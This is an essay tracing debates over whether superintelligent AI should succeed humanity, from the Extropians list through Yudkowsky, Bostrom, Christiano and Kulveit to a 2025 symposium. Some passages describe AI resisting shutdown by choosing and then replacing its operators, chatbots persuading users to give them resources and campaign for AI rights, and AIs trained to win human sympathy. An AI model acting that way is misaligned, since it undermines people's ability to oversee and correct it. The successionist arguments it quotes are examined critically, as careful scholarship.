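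Kindly aliens pose the opposite problem. They are conscious, care about one another and like novelty, but they have inherited nothing from human morals, so on a literal reading of *Value is Fragile* their civilisation should be almost worthless. Yet Yudkowsky had written in the boredom essay that if aliens independently evolved just those few values, "we might even want to be friends". He can hold both views if inheriting human morals is only the most reliable way to get a good successor, and not what makes it good. The aliens got their values by luck or by evolving under pressures like ours, and a machine built to maximize something else would have no such history.

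Read this way, the argument isn't prejudiced. Yudkowsky imagined a critic who finds it bigoted to bind the whole future to the tastes of "four-limbed Squishy Things". He replied that he had no problem with a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, and that he expected one if things went well. But he thought the future would be dull without human values.

### Three replies

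Goertzel never accepted that good values were so unlikely. In *Superintelligence*, a 2015 paper on Bostrom and Yudkowsky, he complained that the two had shown terrible outcomes were possible, then talked as if they had shown such outcomes were likely. He also thought their arguments applied to machines that maximize a fixed reward, whereas a mind could keep developing along with its surroundings. In his 2025 reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he similarly argued that people will not pick an AI at random from all possible minds.

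This is his best point. Engineers train today's AIs on an enormous amount of human writing, so treating each value as an independent coin flip is a poor model of how such an AI turns out. But an AI can learn a great deal about sympathy from novels without having any. A contributor to *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, compared such a machine to a pocket calculator, which solves problems without caring which ones it gets. Saying that some values are attractors doesn't help much either, because Bostrom's workaholics are also an attractor.

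Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, was more willing to let values change. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects his arguments with Yudkowsky, mostly from 2008, he described what people pass on as a growing stock of innovations, with beliefs and values mixed in. He expected those values to keep changing as machines took over more of the work. Our ancestors would have disapproved of much of what we value, and our descendants will probably shock us even if they are all biological. Hanson has since argued that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future.

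Hanson is right that nobody should expect their great-grandchildren to agree with them. A medieval monk would be horrified by modern atheism, but he would find that people still love their children, tell jokes and get bored, so most of Yudkowsky's list has survived so far. The uninhabited society would be a different kind of change, because nobody in it would have any values at all. Still, Hanson's view highlights a problem with stopping the drift in values, because someone would have to control what every future mind may become, as Bostrom's singleton would. Den Otter's question about who monitors the Sysop would apply to that ruler too.

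Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what its operators want, would be morally valuable. Such an AI could still want good things itself, as the kindly aliens do. Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future has to be at least 90 per cent as valuable as an aligned AI's.

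That test is demanding, but it would be easier to pass if alignment looked less likely to work. With only a 30 per cent chance of an aligned AI, and extinction otherwise, a successor worth 0.4 would be the better choice. These figures leave out what would happen to people already alive, since Christiano was mainly asking what the AI would do with the other stars and galaxies.

He noticed that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants, whatever those AIs choose to do. He thought this came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, pursuing some strange goal that developed from profit. Nobody knows whether that would be worth anything, and comparing AIs to children makes it too easy to assume that it would.

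One candidate he took more seriously was a civilisation evolved inside a simulation. Its members would have a history of living together, which might give them something like our values. But running the simulation could mean putting billions of conscious beings through wars and famines to find out whether they deserved to succeed us.

Christiano also worried that people would judge successors by their charm. A company can train an AI to seem lonely, funny or afraid of being switched off, whether or not it feels anything, and customers may well prefer it to one without that training. The automated PepsiCo will have the largest marketing budget, so it has an excellent chance of being accepted as a successor if people choose the machine that is best at winning their sympathy.

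## How rejecting succession became a premise of AI safety

Christiano's question about good successors makes sense only if people can influence which machines succeed them. Yudkowsky would have had no reason to ask it in 1998, when he thought that every superintelligence would do what is right. On that view, it doesn't matter which superintelligence succeeds humanity, and nobody needs to align it with human aims. Trying to do so could even be wrong, because the makers would be imposing their own errors on a wiser mind.

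A small sum shows how much depends on this. Let P be the chance that a superintelligence replaces humanity if nobody works on safety, R the share of that chance that the work removes, and L how much worse the world would be if it happened. Then

Value of the work = P × R × L

If P is 50 per cent and R is 10 per cent, the work is worth 5 per cent of L, which is a lot if L includes eight billion lives. But someone who trusts every superintelligence to act rightly puts L at zero or below, since the machine would replace people only if that were no loss. One of de Garis's Cosmists may consider L negative, in which case the same research does harm. Measuring P or R can't settle this disagreement, so people had to take a position on L before they could agree that there was a problem to work on.

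### A target for Friendly AI

In the spring of 2001 the Singularity Institute told the Extropians list that a draft on Friendly AI was ready for comment. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), came out on 15 June. Yudkowsky treated preventing human extinction as a goal for programmers without trying to prove that humanity ought to survive. He wrote that as long as 95 per cent of people agreed that an AI wiping out the species would be bad from their own point of view, the programmers had "at least one definite target to aim for".

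Yudkowsky had not done a survey, though 95 per cent is surely not too high. It is surprising that he now counted people's own point of view at all, since two years earlier he had dismissed such preferences as mere products of evolution. A Cosmist could reply that wide agreement doesn't make people right. But Yudkowsky was choosing a target, and for that he needed to know what people wanted without having to show that they were right to want it.

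Yudkowsky now treated objective morality as "simply being one of the possibilities". He argued that an AI should behave in much the same way whether such a morality was undiscovered or didn't exist, so it could be kind to people while it looked. In 1999 he had wanted an AI to start with every goal at zero. Now he hoped that if all of an AI's goals fell to zero, it would shut itself down "in an orderly fashion", because its programmers had prepared for this.

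The AI would get its values from what humans have in common. Yudkowsky imagined adding everyone's wishes together. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel, because each centres on a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. A few people who each wanted the whole solar system would have no effect on the result. But a preference for humans over machines would not cancel, because nearly everyone shares it. A critic who considers that preference a prejudice would say Yudkowsky had built it into the design.

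He did not want humanity to stay as it was or to stay in charge, and he saw no "fundamental boundaries, either ethical or physical" that would keep it that way. He expected a successful Friendly AI to become superintelligent quickly and probably to run the solar system as the Sysop. It would offer everyone alive the choice of uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, or staying on Earth. He called people who chose to stay human "pedestrians." He wrote that pedestrians are slow and get rained on, but they have rights, and "You can't just run them over."

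This is still succession, but everyone could choose to take part. Each person would decide what happened to them, but nobody outside the project would have a say in whether to launch the AI. Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he thought legislators would enforce bad theories. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers.

### What an existential risk threatens

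Safety researchers took "existential risk", one of their central terms, from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). *Existential Risks* defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom had a first version ready in 2001, and Yudkowsky quoted the definition in *Creating Friendly AI*.

In 1998, Yudkowsky was ready to rely on trial and error. Bostrom later wrote that this approach cannot work for existential risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors".

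Bostrom divided the disasters into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth suddenly goes extinct. In a crunch, humans survive but never become posthuman. In a shriek, some posthumans emerge but achieve only a small part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth in his list of eleven possible bangs. His example was a machine that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

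But a superintelligence built on Earth would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life, at least if a machine can count as life. If it killed everyone and then thrived, such life would survive, and whether its potential had been curtailed would depend on what the superintelligence did next. The giant calculator is a disaster on any reading because it wastes nearly all of that potential. If the machines instead filled the galaxy with joy and discovery after murdering every human being, the definition, read literally, would not count that future as an existential disaster.

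In a 2015 essay for IEET, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres pointed out the ambiguity. Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, but he also described it as a risk where "humankind as a whole is imperiled", which covers only one species. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used the narrower meaning on its website.

Bostrom had wanted to ensure human survival since at least 1998, so he was not indifferent to the murders. But his definition measures how much the future loses, and a terrible crime may not make the distant future worse. He also considered giving special weight to people already alive, many of whom would like to become posthuman themselves. He pointed out that if a good future has to include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster, because almost all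 of them would already be dead. He left that problem open. If the definition gave existing people special weight, it would count their killing by machines as a catastrophe, but it would also count a long delay for the sake of caution as one.

Someone who wanted humans to stay human and in charge for ever would also object to Bostrom's list, because it classes that outcome as a crunch.

### Asking what humanity would want

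By May 2004, Yudkowsky had stopped arguing that AI should not succeed humanity and had started on work that took this for granted. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) listed three tasks for anyone building Friendly AI: keeping its goal stable while it rewrote itself, choosing "something nice to do with the AI", and finding a design that would not automatically wipe out the human species. He thought the last was the hardest. He no longer asked whether wiping out the species might be right. He also compared debating what the AI should do, before anyone could make it do anything in particular, to planning the victory party before the revolution.

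Yudkowsky proposed an answer anyway. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. An AI would work out the same thing for humanity, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where people's improved wishes agreed. If those wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut down.

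The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, our distant, wiser selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a decent one to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Strength of feeling would count too, so a clear, strong wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a muddled preference held by 60 per cent.

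The same rules make succession difficult without forbidding it. Our wiser selves might conclude that machines should replace us. Because that instruction would be drastic, very specific and baffling to most people today, the AI would need overwhelming agreement before acting on it. A fairly small group with firm objections could probably block it.

However, all of these votes are calculated predictions of how people would vote. Yudkowsky thought that in dealings between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He did not apply this rule to a superintelligence. He thought a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would be little better than a murderer. Overruling Fred is reasonable when he is about to kill himself by mistake. But in the case of succession, the AI could overrule living people who refuse if it predicts that better versions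 of them would have agreed.

### Two versions of the premise

The weak form of the premise is that superhuman AI must not take humanity's place by default, or without human choice. The strong form is that AI must never take humanity's place, even if people choose it. Nothing in the three founding documents supports the strong form, and Bostrom's definition leaves open some cases that even the weak form rules out.

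Later documents from people worried about AI mostly keep to the weak form. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and insisted that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, a complaint about who decides. Two years later the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), called successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous", but allowed that some future humanity might want "some handover" after becoming much wiser. He thinks successionists benefit from confusing the claim that some kind of succession may someday be desirable with the claim that the kinds likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. The weak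 form of the premise denies only the second claim.

A supporter of the strong form would say that Kulveit concedes too much. Most people who want human grandchildren do not want them merely because humans still have room to improve. Pope Leo comes closer to this position in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which describes a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human" (quoted in Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). Samuel groups the Pope's position with the view that people should use technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species.

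Transhumanists can't easily accept that AI must never succeed humanity, and many people who shaped AI safety, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, never gave up the hope of becoming more than human. If a person may grow step by step into a superhuman mind, it is hard to explain why a mind that started out in a computer must never take the lead.

The weak form is easier to defend, but it is vague about whose choice counts. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed that a few programmers launch the AI and that everyone then choose their own future. In 2004 he wanted to consult an idealised version of humanity, and the 2023 letter implied that the public should decide through its elected representatives. A company could claim that its customers chose succession by accepting the terms of service. Because the premise doesn't specify who has to agree, or to what, people with very different plans can all accept it.

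### Does the premise define the field?

People were worrying about intelligent machines long before a few transhumanists decided not to hand over the world to them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, collected these earlier ideas in a timeline that he posted as lukeprog (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The novelist Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and called for a "war to the death" against machines, with no exceptions. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control.

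I. J. Good went furthest, making a large part of the case for alignment by 1970, two decades before the Extropians list existed. In 1959 he wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why people could not rely on switching such a machine off. It could recommend older men who were not afraid of losing their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's motives, as they should with politicians.

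Good had some sympathy with the other side too. He thought that a world of unconscious machines would be pointless, but that its value would be zero, which he considered better than that of many human societies, where most people had lived in misery. In 1982 he suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy, including the ethics needed to design the machine properly. Good had thus anticipated Yudkowsky's 1998 position.

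The premise that machines should serve people is older than the mailing lists. Good stated it in 1959 without defending it. On the lists, a group of clever people denied it at length. Bostrom had to work out what was wrong with their denial, and so did Yudkowsky, who had been one of the people denying it.

Much of AI safety also comes from ordinary engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, discusses a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. People can want to prevent this without having a view on whether AI should succeed humanity.

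The same goes for research on the harm AI already does. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* distinguishes people who work on accountability, transparency and fairness from those who worry about extinction. If a faulty algorithm rejects a man's mortgage application because of his postcode, he has a legitimate complaint even if he hopes that machines will succeed humanity.

Successionists also need some of the technical work, because the tools for giving a machine a chosen set of values don't depend on which values people choose. Someone who wants joyful and curious successors has to work out how to build a machine with those traits, and an AI that accidentally ended up pursuing only paperclips would ruin their plans as well as everyone else's.

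The premise does matter to people trying to stop superhuman AI from taking control of the future. They have to persuade governments and companies to accept costs and delays, and L in the formula is the reason to accept them. In her summary of an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, recorded in June 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi reports Sun's worry that safety policy is hard to advance if prominent people can't even agree that humans should stay in control.

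### A symposium in New York

Some of those people met in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox describes the meeting as an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told the audience that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

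If experience is what matters, people matter because they have experiences. Comparing humanity to a torch that passes on its flame obscures this by making people sound like equipment. Creating AI that also has experiences doesn't require ending humanity.

Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was fine if humans did not survive. He reasoned that AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on, and said that on the cosmic level "I'm okay with it". This is Moravec's argument from inheritance, with a training set in place of a culture, and it fails in the same way if the AI learns people's words without their values. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then take it "off the leash". He expected only a select group to make the transition. That would violate even the weak form of the premise unless everyone else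 agreed to be left behind.

Samuel calls successionism influential rather than fringe, and points out that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the meeting. But attending didn't imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that successionism is still rare. The article, like the list archives, is better evidence that the view exists than of how many people hold it.

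### Why builders might like the idea

Kulveit tried to explain why successionism might spread among such people. He started from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs also cause errors, and people feel the conflict as discomfort. An idea that relieves a common discomfort will tend to spread, whether or not it is true.

Kulveit listed five sources of discomfort about AI. Most people who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. People are sad about becoming obsolete and dread extinction. They also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort because, on this view, AI will replace us, this is good, and the people building it are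 heroes.

Kulveit mentions three ideas that were already available to build on: Moravec's mind children, the charge of speciesism and the belief that history has a direction. He adds that some chatbots now spread related ideas themselves, since users are more likely to protect a chatbot that convinces them it is conscious.

This is plausible, but the pressure he describes should be strongest when AGI (AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's) is near, and among people close to its development. Moravec wrote *Mind Children* decades before he expected such machines to exist. Yudkowsky was a teenager without a laboratory when he began writing to the Extropians list. The theory partly fits him, because he meant to build the superintelligence himself, which gave him a heroic part to play. It fits less well with his suspicion of convenient beliefs and his willingness to be killed.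 Discomfort may help explain why successionism appeals to people now, but the idea attracted followers on the lists without much of it.

Kulveit said he was setting aside whether successionism is true, so his explanation of its appeal does not show that the view is false. Suppose that 30 per cent of AI researchers would become successionists whether the view were right or wrong, because it relieves the same discomfort in both cases. Meeting a roomful of successionists would then be no evidence for or against the view. Someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance before meeting them should still give it 1 per cent afterwards, and only an argument about succession itself could lower that figure.

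The same sort of explanation applies to everyone. People who reject succession want to go on living, and those who warn about AI may enjoy thinking they are saving the world.

Kulveit put some direct arguments in an appendix. He noted that some versions of ChatGPT had persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, although hardly anyone would want those versions to run the future. This supports Christiano's worry about choosing successors for their charm. Kulveit also argued that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants to hand it to machines would mainly have to use force or trickery. This is his best argument, because it holds even if the machines would be better than we are. It doesn't count against a handover that people freely choose, a possibility he had allowed for. His appeal to our ancestors' struggles and sacrifices to get us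 here is weaker, because many of them also struggled to conquer their neighbours and nobody feels bound to continue that.

### The list meets again

On 9 January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, all former regulars on the Extropians list, met online to argue about AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a firmly pro-AI writer, describes the video of the meeting. Max More stressed the danger of not using AGI, because ageing will kill everyone now alive and AGI might prevent it. Yudkowsky said that everyone would die if anybody built a superintelligence with today's methods, since nobody understands how the resulting systems work. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project.

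Yudkowsky has also reversed his position on bans. In 2001 he argued that giving up AI was impossible, because any nation that ignored the ban would develop it first. He said he would like to see people get rid of nuclear weapons, as a test, before they claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing. In 2026 he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war.

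The other panelists preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to his demand for near-perfect safety, and some thought people might do better to enhance their own brains. Vita-More remarked that they were "not aligned," even though they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

In Mindplex's account, Max More wanted to build AGI so that people now alive would not die, and Yudkowsky wanted to stop it for the same reason. Nobody seems to have argued that humans should make way for something greater. The account is short and may have left out such an argument, but its writer would have had little reason to omit it. He thinks that the future belongs to superintelligence and calls AIs "our mind children", though even he hopes for peaceful coexistence.

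### Shared roots

This agreement would not reassure Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, or Émile Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argued that the people racing to build AGI and many of those warning about it belong to the same family of movements. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argued that their members use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability while building systems that concentrate power and harm marginalised groups.

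The mailing lists support much of the account of shared origins. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and More were posting to the same list in the 1990s. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Under Bostrom's definition, it is a catastrophe if humans never become posthuman, so a person who wants humanity to continue as it is may see little difference between the two camps.

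But a shared origin doesn't refute a view, and neither does an attractive conclusion. From the late 1990s, Bostrom disagreed fundamentally with some of his fellow subscribers about whether it would be acceptable for a superintelligence to kill everyone. The eugenicists' worst crime was to decide which people should reproduce without asking them. That is a good reason to ask whether the weak form of the premise protects people who don't want to be transformed, but it doesn't show that everyone who hopes to upload would force uploading on others.

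Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that does not depend on where anyone's ideas came from. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job because they know what it has to do and under what conditions. AGI has no such specification, since it is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore argued that nobody can properly test whether it is safe, and they urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. If they are right, nobody can check a developer's promise that AGI will take humanity's place only with humanity's permission.
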